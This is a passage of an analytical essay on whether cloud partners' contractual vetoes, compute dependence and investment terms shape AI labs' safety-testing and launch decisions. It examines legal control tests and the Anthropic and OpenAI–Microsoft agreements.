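The same authority issued two decisions on Anthropic in late 2024. In September, in the Amazon case, it found that Anthropic's UK revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small for UK merger law to apply, so it never decided whether Amazon had material influence. In November, in the case of Google's parent, Alphabet, it considered the investment, the supply of computing power and a non-exclusive agreement to distribute Anthropic's models, and concluded that Google had not acquired material influence. The Alphabet decision supports the view more clearly than the OpenAI decision does, but both predate the much larger deals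 of 2026.

Under UK merger guidance, a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes is presumed to have material influence, because a stake of that size normally lets its holder block special resolutions, such as a change to the company's constitution. The power to block rare but fundamental changes can therefore be enough for material influence in UK law, even though an accountant would disregard it as a protective right.

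### The EU test and the Toshiba case

EU merger law defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a company. Under the European Commission's guidance, a veto can give control even if its holder never uses it, but only if it covers strategic matters, such as the budget, the business plan, major investments or the choice of senior managers. The usual protections for minority shareholders, such as vetoes over charter changes or new capital, don't give control. The accounting rules make much the same distinction.

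The EU courts considered an unused veto in a case about television tubes. In 2003 Toshiba and the company now called Panasonic moved their tube businesses into a joint venture, owned 35.5% by Toshiba and 64.5% by Panasonic. The venture took part in a price-fixing cartel. The Commission held both parents liable because it found that they had exercised decisive influence over the venture, and Toshiba challenged the decision.

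Toshiba's agreement with Panasonic gave it a veto over their venture's business plan during a start-up period. The two companies later extended this period, so Toshiba kept the veto for as long as it held its stake. Toshiba argued that a veto showed at most that it could have influenced the venture, not that it had. It had never used the veto, and some of its other rights were ordinary protections for a minority shareholder.

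The EU's General Court rejected these arguments in 2015 (case T-104/13), and the Court of Justice upheld its reasoning in *Toshiba v Commission* (2017). The judges reasoned that a company must consult anyone with a veto over a decision, and get their approval, before taking it. Toshiba's never having refused therefore did not show that it lacked decisive influence. The General Court had considered the veto over the business plan sufficient in itself, and the Court of Justice found no error of law in this. If the contracts provided for the parents to decide the venture's conduct jointly, a court could infer that they had done so unless concrete evidence showed otherwise.

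The courts also gave some weight to narrower rights. Toshiba had put 26.5 billion yen into the venture and could block investments of 1 billion yen (about €8.5 million) or more. The judges took this fairly low threshold as a sign that Toshiba could exercise decisive influence. They held that its vetoes over new shares and dividends were a further sign, even though those vetoes served to protect minority shareholders. Toshiba remained jointly liable for a fine of about €82.8 million.

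*Toshiba* is the clearest legal authority against assuming that an unused veto has no influence. Its reasoning applies best when a company must get approval in advance, because the holder then hears about every proposal, and an unused veto means only that it has never refused one. If an AI lab needed a partner's approval for a yearly plan that set aside computing power for safety tests, the partner would take part in that decision every year, even if it always agreed. The reasoning has little bearing on a right to complain after a breach, or on a veto over a sale that nobody has proposed.

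Besides its vetoes, Toshiba appointed four of the venture's ten directors and one of its two legal representatives, and the venture couldn't have closed two of its subsidiaries in 2005 without Toshiba's consent. The judges were deciding who should be held liable for a cartel, and participation in the venture's strategy was enough for that. They did not have to find that the venture had dropped or changed a plan because it expected Toshiba to object. The Court of Justice noted that merger control is a different issue.

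### Delaware and power actually exercised

Many US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a controlling shareholder owes duties to the company and its other shareholders. Anyone with more than half the votes counts as a controller, even without exercising control. A smaller shareholder counts only if it has exercised control over the company in general or over a particular transaction.

The Delaware Supreme Court applied this rule to Larry Ellison, a founder of the software company Oracle, in *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation* (January 2025). Ellison held about 28.8% of Oracle when it bought NetSuite, another software company in which he owned shares. He stayed out of the negotiations, which a committee of independent directors handled. Shareholders sued, arguing that he was so powerful that it didn't matter whether he had interfered.

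That is the legal form of the argument from anticipated reactions. The trial judge accepted that Ellison probably could have controlled the deal but found that he had not tried to, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that "the potential ability to exercise control is not sufficient". Both courts relied on evidence from a ten-day trial that Oracle's directors and managers had not been afraid to disagree with Ellison, and that he had avoided discussing the deal with the committee.

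The case supports the view that unused power may have no effect. But the judges could conclude this only because they had witnesses and internal documents, which outsiders rarely have for an AI lab. Evidence that directors were willing to disagree is also less convincing if proposals expected to cause trouble never reached the board.

An earlier Delaware case shows how protective rights can give an investor control of a company. The technology company Basho had given an investor, Georgetown, rights to block new financing, which on paper were ordinary protections against unwanted share issues. In a 2018 opinion, the judge, Laster, found that these rights gave Georgetown effective control once Basho was running out of money. National Law Review's *Controller Breaches Fiduciary Duties Coercing Onerous Financing Terms* explains that Georgetown used them to close off other options until Basho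 had to accept its terms. An AI lab short of cash could come under an investor's control in the same way.

Willkie's *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Minority Shareholder* (2018) lists other signs of control from the same opinion, including leverage over a company as a key customer or supplier, and a cloud partner could be both. *Controllers* (2020), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, reports that another Delaware judge later accepted that vetoes might amount to actual control in the right circumstances. Courts have long considered practical power. In 1912, the US Supreme Court found that the railway company Union Pacific controlled another company in which it held a 37.5% stake, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) recounts.

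In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed the definition of a controlling stockholder. The term now covers only someone who holds a majority of the votes for directors, has a right to choose a majority of the board, or holds at least a third of the votes together with managerial authority that gives equivalent power, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Enacts Important Corporate Law Reforms* (2025). A cloud partner with non-voting shares and a long list of vetoes does not seem to qualify. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

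Lawyers disagree about how much of the older case law still applies. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) disputes several professors' claim that the new definition applies only to the law's own safe harbours (approval procedures that protect a deal from challenge). If the professors are right, courts could still use the approach in Basho to treat an investor as a controller even if it doesn't meet the statutory definition.

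Fisch and Davidoff Solomon criticise the new definition of control for a different reason. In 2024 a Delaware court struck down an agreement that required the investment bank Moelis & Company to get its founder's consent for eighteen categories of board action. Within months the legislature passed a law allowing such contracts, and in 2025 it defined control mainly by who can choose the board. A shareholder could therefore acquire the power to make a decision in the board's place without counting as a controller. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon would treat such a shareholder as a controller for that decision, but not everyone who uses a contractual right. They also cite research which found that vetoes as sweeping as the Moelis founder's were rare at public companies and often short-lived.

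*Influence Without Control* (2026), which draws on interviews with corporate advisers, argues that the 2025 law lets parties choose in advance whether an investor has legal control, rather than leaving a judge to decide later. An investor can stay below a third of the votes and get the influence it wants in other ways. A cloud partner's legal status as a non-controller will then be a weaker guide to how much influence it has.

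### Why the answers differ

Suppose a cloud partner owns 20% of a lab in non-voting shares. The lab needs its approval for the yearly budget and for any new senior shares, and the partner has never refused. The tests would probably treat the two rights as follows:

| Test | Approval of the budget | Approval of new senior shares |
|---|---|---|
| US accounting | Can stop a majority owner from consolidating the lab | Does not count |
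| UK merger law | Can contribute to material influence | Can also contribute, especially if the lab is short of cash |
| EU merger law | Can amount to control, alone or with others | Normally not enough |
| EU cartel liability | Strong evidence of decisive influence | Supporting evidence |
| Delaware's 2025 definition | Not enough | Not enough |

The answers differ because the tests have different purposes. Accountants want one company to report another's assets only if it can direct their use. Merger authorities try to prevent harm, so they can't wait for a partner to use its power. In a cartel case, the harm has already happened, and the Commission wants to stop parent companies from escaping fines by acting through a subsidiary. Delaware judges want proof that a minority shareholder actually took control, because the duties they impose can cost the shareholder a lot of money.

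Only the Delaware test gives much weight to a right going unused, and even under that test a majority shareholder counts as a controller without acting. The second view has stronger support when it relies on what the rights cover rather than on their going unused. US accountants and the EU's merger guidance disregard ordinary protective rights, although the UK guidance, *Toshiba* and the Basho case show that such rights can still matter.

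None of the tests for control requires anyone to consider safety. Accountants look at the activities that affect a company's returns, merger authorities at its behaviour in the market, and Delaware's judges at whether shareholders were treated fairly. Six extra weeks of testing a model might barely affect any of these and still give testers time to find a dangerous fault. A partner that meets none of the tests for control could still be the reason that the lab allowed only two extra weeks instead of six.

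## The view that dependence on compute and capital matters more than any veto

On the third view, a lab's dependence on a partner influences it more than the partner's consent rights do. A lab that relies on one company for compute (computing power), and perhaps for its next funding round, will weigh that company's wishes whether or not the company can formally block anything. For example, if a cloud partner gave up all its consent rights, the lab would still need the partner's chips.

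The idea comes from research on organisations. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organisations respond to whoever controls the resources they need. They respond more strongly the more important the resource is, the more freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and the fewer other sources there are. A resource can be important without costing much. Electricity is a small part of an office's budget, but few offices could work without it.

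An AI lab can't train or serve models without compute, and compute is expensive. Sean calculated that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs equaled about 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It is harder to judge how free a supplier is to take its compute elsewhere, because a company that has signed a ten-year supply contract can't simply sell the same chips to someone else. Pfeffer and Salancik added that dependence gives power only if it is unequal, so a supplier that needs the lab just as much has little power over it.

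### Hold-up

Economists call a similar problem hold-up. One company makes an investment that is worth much less outside its relationship with another company, which then demands better terms.

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the example of a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). The owner rents the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running it costs the owner $1,500 a day, and paying off the machine costs another $4,000. No other publisher would pay more than $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can cut the rent to just above $3,500. The owner will accept, because that still beats any other offer and covers the running costs. The publisher gains nearly $2,000 a day, and the owner no longer recovers the full cost of the machine.

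A lab that has spent years fitting its software to one supplier's chips is in the owner's position. The supplier could ask for a higher price or an earlier launch. In the worked example with invented numbers, a delay of *d* weeks was worth 12*d* − *d*² to the lab, which did best with six weeks, worth 36. Suppose the supplier has no right over launches, but moving to another supplier would cost the lab 16. A lab that moves keeps its six weeks and ends up with 20, the same as if it stayed and tested for two weeks. The supplier can therefore push the delay down to two weeks without any contractual right to do so.

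In general, the shortest delay the lab will accept is 6 − √*S* weeks, where *S* is the cost of moving. If *S* is only 4, the supplier can't get the delay below four weeks. As with a veto, the threat works only if the lab believes it, and a supplier that drives the lab away loses its business.

Oliver Williamson explained how companies become dependent on a supplier in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A buyer may have many suppliers to choose from before it signs a contract, but it has far fewer real alternatives once it has invested in working with one. No contract covers everything that might happen, so the two sides have to bargain again when something unexpected comes up, such as testers finding a dangerous fault a week before launch.

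### How the pressure reaches a lab

FTC staff warned that cloud partnerships could raise a developer's switching costs through contractual commitments, such as exclusivity, and through technical barriers. Ferguson dismissed that part of the study as speculation, but Anthropic's 2026 filings support part of it. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. It told investors that the software for dividing work among them took "years of significant investment" to build, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A lab without such software couldn't change suppliers in the weeks before a launch.

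Compute bought in a hurry is also expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at well above its multi-year contract prices. The company named this as one of two main reasons for its operating loss.

Minimum spending commitments make leaving even more expensive. Because Anthropic owes its minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, moving work elsewhere can mean paying twice. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can leave Google, Amazon or Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it. FTC staff found that labs also had to spend much of a partner's investment on that partner's cloud.

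A revenue share gives a partner a reason to oppose delays, but it also makes them cheaper for the lab. Suppose a partner takes 20% of a lab's sales, and a delay would cost $1 billion in sales. The partner loses $200 million, and the lab's own loss falls from $1 billion to $800 million. A revenue share therefore speeds up a launch only if the lab cares about pleasing the partner.

An investor can also refuse to fund the next stage, or offer a lower price for it. Some of Google's and Amazon's promised funding for Anthropic already depends on targets. How much a refusal would hurt depends on who else will pay. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. Anthropic also expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 public offering and a private sale alongside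 it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Investors' influence through funding therefore looks weak at Anthropic for now, though it could be strong at a lab that is running out of cash.

Anthropic acknowledged some of these dangers in its prospectus, warning that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business. Lawyers list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning is only modest evidence that its managers were worried, and it concerns supply rather than safety.

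### How much the labs have committed

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $269 billion in Rijo (2026), *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, to "roughly $800b" in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Forlini's article gives $417 billion, and Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives up to $750 billion. The totals differ mostly because of what each writer counted and when.

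| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $269 billion | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft in the October filing (later $276 billion) |
| $417 billion | Agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to twenty years |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus an estimate for further capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
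| About $800 billion | A rounded figure for all compute commitments, published when the filing's own total was still blank |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's total for purchase commitments and leases, filed on 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same total, filed on 10 November |

The $417 billion is the most confusing of these figures. Forlini calls it a compute deal with various providers, while Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, call it future leases. Leases seem more likely, since Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, counted $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by June but that had not yet started. If so, the $417 billion probably leaves out most of the minimum cloud spending commitments that make up the $269 billion.

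Anthropic may not have to pay the largest total in full. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) points out that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls under agreements that a party can end or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance. But the total leaves out $125–150 billion of later capacity on Google's TPU chips. A manager deciding on a launch would care more about the bills due soon, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts at $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026.

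In October 2025, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In the same deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity. In July 2026, Microsoft gave up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, as Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*.

### What a 90-day delay costs

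Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a test for any lab's safety commitments. Before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue, what the lab would still owe its customers, and how its cash, forecasts and staff pay would change. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, intends the test to show whether a pause would cause a financial crisis. In Sharma's view, a board that has budgeted only for speed has already biased its decision against delay.

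A hypothetical lab earns $10 billion every 90 days from its existing products. It spends $6 billion on compute, including $1.5 billion for capacity reserved for a new model, and $3 billion on everything else. The new model should add $2 billion of revenue in its first 90 days. If the lab delays the model, it loses $0.5 billion of revenue from customers who leave for a rival, owes $0.2 billion to customers who were promised the model, and spends $0.1 billion on extra tests.

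| $ billion over 90 days (invented) | Launch on time | Delay, fixed compute bills | Delay, compute paid for by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Compute | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Other costs | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Left over | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The delay costs the lab $2.8 billion with fixed bills, but would cost $1.3 billion if the lab could hand back the reserved capacity. The minimum commitment has therefore more than doubled the cost of being cautious, without anyone at the cloud company having to express an opinion.

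Whether the lab can afford the delay depends on its savings. It can if it has $20 billion in the bank. Suppose instead that it has $1 billion, and that an investor will pay a $4 billion instalment only if revenue for the period reaches $11 billion. Launching on time would leave the lab with $8 billion. Delaying would make it miss the revenue target and leave it with $1.2 billion, too little to cover a $3 billion chip payment due the following week.

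Anthropic looks much more like the lab with savings. The $70.7 billion due over twelve months is about $17 billion every 90 days, and Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it plans its compute purchases for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. That margin could also pay for a pause. But a listed company's share price may fall if it misses its forecasts, which would directly reduce the wealth of staff who hold shares.

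Fixed bills for reserved chips make a delay more expensive, but the lab can still use the chips during the delay. It can run the extra safety tests on them, which makes the testing cheaper because the lab is paying for the chips anyway, or use them to serve existing customers. The analyst Nick Patience cited a November 2026 survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month.

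### The supplier's side

The dependence is often mutual. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the company's total and more than Xbox did. A few weeks before that quarter ended, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) put the share of Microsoft's AI revenue that depended on OpenAI at around 70%. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract. In a quarrel with Anthropic, Amazon would risk that business as well as its stake in the lab.

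SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI and computing business, is an even better example. It rents computing capacity to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either company can end the two agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. That right lets SpaceXAI make a serious threat without a veto. But SpaceX got 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, so it would lose a great deal of revenue by ending the supply over a launch date.

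Williamson saw such mutual exposure as protection, because each side has something to lose. Long contracts also help. A cloud company that withheld contracted capacity because it disliked a safety delay would presumably be in breach, which could free Anthropic to leave. The company would have to apply any pressure through things the contract doesn't promise, such as extra capacity in a shortage or good terms at renewal.

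Labs also spread their purchases, as Pfeffer and Salancik would have predicted. Anthropic has three large cloud suppliers, and it has begun leasing chips in dedicated data centres to reduce its reliance on them. This weakens any single supplier's threats. Patience replies that the big cloud companies still own most of the capacity and so keep considerable say over Anthropic's costs. Having several suppliers also doesn't ease the pressure on safety decisions if all three would like an early launch. The lab's fixed bills are just as large when it divides them among several companies.

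Anthropic also withheld its Claude Mythos model from public release in April 2026 while reportedly preparing for its IPO, according to Nolan's *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026). This is evidence against a strong form of the dependence view, in which a lab with huge bills can't afford to hold a model back. It is weaker evidence against a milder form, because Nolan thought the decision could pay off commercially in the long run.

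### When a right makes dependence usable

Dependence alone may not influence a launch date, because a supplier whose only threat is to end the relationship will rarely make that threat in a dispute over three weeks of testing. A contractual right can give it a smaller, more believable threat, such as holding back one payment. In the Basho case, the investor had power because it could veto new financing and the company had almost no cash.

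Klein, Crawford and Alchian described an exclusivity clause that unintentionally gave a supplier leverage over its customer. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. The clause was meant to protect Fisher, which had to invest in equipment for one customer. When demand for closed cars rose sharply, General Motors could not switch suppliers, and by their account Fisher used the contract to keep prices high and refused to build its plants nearby. Ronald Coase and other economists later disputed that this hold-up happened, so the case is safer as an illustration than as evidence. An exclusivity clause at an AI lab could work the same way, by removing the other suppliers that would have limited the partner's demands.

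This makes the third view hard to separate from the view that unused rights work through anticipation. Both predict that a lab will shorten its testing before the partner complains. They differ in what should happen when only one of the two things changes:

| Change | If anticipation of the right matters most | If dependence matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The partner gives up its right, but the lab still needs its chips | Testing gets longer | No change |
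| The partner keeps its right, but the lab finds a second supplier | Little change | Testing gets longer |

The first row is the better test, because longer testing in the second case would fit both views. A new supplier can also make the old partner less willing to use its veto, for fear of losing the lab's business.

In OpenAI's October 2025 agreement, Microsoft lost a right and OpenAI took on a much larger commitment, so both things changed at once. The July 2026 change is closer to the first row, because Microsoft gave up its exclusive access but OpenAI was still bringing it $10 billion a quarter afterwards. If exclusivity had been holding back OpenAI's safety testing or staged releases, these should have become longer or more common from that summer, compared with labs whose contracts did not change.

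Anthropic's listing is a weaker test of this view. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved its remaining conditional funding, and Anthropic's cloud commitment to Google stayed in place. But the same share sale left Anthropic with so much cash that it needed every investor less. Longer testing in 2027 would be consistent with either view.

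## Do OpenAI's agreements reach safety decisions?

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early contracts with Microsoft comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in California in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it when it was purely a nonprofit, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over its shift toward profit-making, and accused Microsoft of helping. The exhibits and testimony, together with OpenAI's later announcements, make it possible to assess which of the main terms could affect a safety decision.

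### Approval of "major decisions"

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm in 2019. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June of that year, the investment gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reported that a major decision needed the approval of limited partners (the outside investors) who had together contributed most of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so the others could not reach a majority without it.

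Going by that list, the right was protective and wouldn't cover six more weeks of testing. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, seems to have described something broader at the trial. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft had obtained a right to participate in major decisions that affected its commercialisation of the technology. Withholding or long delaying a model that Microsoft planned to build into its products would affect commercialisation.

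The two descriptions may refer to different clauses, since the CMA also found consent provisions in the companies' commercial agreement. The memo is the more reliable source on the investor's right because someone at OpenAI wrote it when the deal was made, while the broader description is a reporter's paraphrase of testimony given seven years later. None of the disclosed terms from 2019 to 2023 gives Microsoft an outright veto over launches, though the companies also had a joint Deployment Safety Board.

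Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who handles investments and acquisitions, testified that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request, GeekWire reported from the trial. OpenAI made at least one such request, for its 2025 restructuring, and Microsoft agreed after months of bargaining. As in *Toshiba*, the absence of rejections doesn't show that the right had no influence, because OpenAI may have changed or dropped plans before asking.

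### Access to staff and technology

Microsoft also had the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future it can place one for every ten OpenAI employees.

An embedded engineer can't order a launch but may hear, long before the partner gets formal notice, that the testers want more time. This leaves the partner better informed (a higher *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model).

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology could matter more. Microsoft could make products from that technology, and only the two companies could sell it. Suppose OpenAI's testers find a fault in a model and OpenAI doesn't release it to the public. If Microsoft is entitled to a copy, it can still decide for itself whether to use the model.

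Microsoft also expected OpenAI to meet a revenue target, which may not have been in any contract. According to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, the goal people there mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders needed OpenAI to reach that target to justify their next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. Such a target is more relevant to safety decisions than a veto over mergers, because delaying a launch past the end of the year makes the target harder to reach.

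### What the court decided

Redmondmag's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft's Role in OpenAI-Musk Showdown*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Musk's lawyers disputed Nadella's testimony that Microsoft had rights to technology but not control. They argued that Microsoft's approval rights amounted to control over OpenAI's change from nonprofit to for-profit. Under their questioning, Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft had at one time contributed 98% of the for-profit's capital, so major transactions effectively required Microsoft's approval.

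Nadella also had to explain his 2023 remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". According to American Bazaar, he said he meant to assure customers that they could count on Microsoft after Altman's dismissal. The explanation is believable and fits the distinction between access and control, because a company that can keep selling its partner's technology through a crisis has a strong position even if it can't tell the partner what to do.

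The court never chose between the two readings. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent to trial the claim that Microsoft aided a breach of charitable trust, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). In May, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't need to consider Microsoft's part, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. The judge dismissed that claim along with the rest. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Microsoft welcomed the dismissal of the claims "as untimely".

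Microsoft's win is therefore not evidence that its rights were weak. A ruling on the merits might not have helped much with safety either, because the claim concerned a charity's assets and the judge had warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a broad trial of AI's dangers.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

One of the early rights belonged to OpenAI, whose board could decide alone when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as an AI system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as people or better. Microsoft's first agreements gave it no rights to technology developed after OpenAI reached AGI, so the board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring AGI. The board is not known to have done so.

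This clause had a more direct link to safety than any of Microsoft's approval rights. A nonprofit board that thought a model too powerful to sell could have kept it out of Microsoft's products without anyone else's approval. But the clause was poorly suited to this purpose, because a model can be dangerous long before it matches people at most tasks, for example if it is very good at breaking into computer systems. The clause also didn't help with a model that just needed more testing. A declaration would have been worth a great deal of money to OpenAI, so the board would have had trouble convincing others that it was judging only the technology.

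The clause still gave OpenAI some bargaining power when the two companies renegotiated in 2025. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, describes it as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one high-performing model. Microsoft therefore bargained over the right because of what OpenAI might do with it, much as Friedrich's rule would predict. But the known effects were on the licence, and nobody has shown that the clause changed a test or a launch.

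Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI's board can no longer decide alone that AGI has been reached, because an independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also kept its rights to models and products until 2032. OpenAI (2025) says these rights include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but doesn't define the guardrails. They may allow OpenAI to withhold a model it considers dangerous, which would preserve the most useful part of the old clause. But if they only limit what Microsoft may do with such a model, OpenAI's board gave up its only contractual way to keep the most advanced models from Microsoft.

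### A veto, a deadline and the 2025 restructuring

Microsoft was in a strong position in these talks because OpenAI needed its approval. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered this change. Microsoft had no board seat and, in Wetter's words, "zero voting rights".

OpenAI also had a deadline, because SoftBank had made its funding conditional on the restructuring closing by the end of 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) put that funding at $22.5 billion. If Microsoft refused its approval, OpenAI couldn't restructure and would lose SoftBank's money. Microsoft's veto was strong because OpenAI's fall-back was so poor, as with the school budgets in Romer and Rosenthal's model. SoftBank wanted the restructuring to go ahead, but its condition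 had made OpenAI's fall-back worse.

Investors who bought shares in 2024 also reportedly had a right to reclaim their money if the restructuring failed, but the terms of that right are not public. Nolan lists the venture firm Thrive along with SoftBank among the investors whose promised funding depended on the restructuring. That condition let them withhold new money, not recover money they had already invested. OpenAI met the restructuring condition on 28 October 2025, so neither right should have any force now.

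The bargaining in the court documents was mostly about price. Microsoft's bank valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank valued it at $353 billion. The companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft. New investment then diluted that stake to about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. There is no sign that Microsoft asked for faster launches or less testing in return for its approval.

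The restructuring affected safety because it settled who would oversee the people who make safety decisions. The pressure over this seems to have come from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI also needed. OpenAI had first planned to free the for-profit from the nonprofit's oversight, but it dropped that part of the plan to win their approval. The investors' deadline may have helped the attorneys general, since OpenAI stood to lose $22.5 billion in December and so had a reason to make concessions to anyone who could delay the restructuring. This is only an inference from the timing, but the investors' conditions could have strengthened safety oversight without the investors intending it.

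### Terms from October 2025 that touch releases

Most of the other October terms were commercial, such as the $250 billion cloud commitment, the end of Microsoft's right of first refusal, and the OpenAI API's continued exclusivity on Azure until AGI. Three less prominent terms relate more closely to safety.

OpenAI announced that it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". The wording implies that earlier agreements had restricted these releases. Releasing an open-weight model is a serious safety decision because anyone can download it, and the developer can't withdraw it if it proves dangerous. OpenAI hasn't published the criteria, which may be meant to keep the strongest models off the internet for safety, to protect the value of Microsoft's licence, or both. In either case, a contract with a commercial partner helps determine which open-weight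 models OpenAI may release.

Another term covers models that OpenAI never releases. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever comes first. OpenAI counts models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as part of this research, which suggests that Microsoft has some claim even to models OpenAI decides not to release. Nolan reads the terms more narrowly, as not giving Microsoft the weights or core architecture of research models. If Nolan is right, OpenAI can withhold a model from everyone, including Microsoft.

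OpenAI also limited the computing power Microsoft can use for its models if it uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself before anyone has declared that AGI has been reached. The limit was well above the computing power used to train the leading models of 2025, so it did not restrict Microsoft at the time.

The published terms don't show whether Microsoft kept its right to approve major decisions after the restructuring. That right had depended on Microsoft contributing most of the capital. If a similar majority rule applied to shares, Microsoft's 27% stake would not give it a veto on its own.

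### The 2026 amendment and what is in force

Amazon's February 2026 investment in OpenAI came with a plan for OpenAI to buy capacity on Amazon's own chips. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and contracts, says Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action. Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement. Microsoft may have gained something from a right it only hinted at using, but the dispute was about who could sell OpenAI's products, not how OpenAI tested them.

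OpenAI (2026) announced the amended terms on 27 April. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. Comparing OpenAI's safety testing and staged releases before and after exclusivity ended could separate the effect of a right from the effect of dependence. Malik's article placed the end of exclusivity in July, but any change could have started in the spring.

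Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and OpenAI's products "will ship first on Azure" unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need. Of the partner rights known to be in force, this one bears most directly on launch decisions. It doesn't oblige OpenAI to launch anything, so OpenAI can test a model for another six weeks without breaching it. But it could restrict a staged release. If OpenAI wanted to try a risky product with a few customers on Amazon's cloud, it might have to offer it on Azure first. As with the parity term that FTC staff described, a lot depends on whether a small trial counts as shipping.

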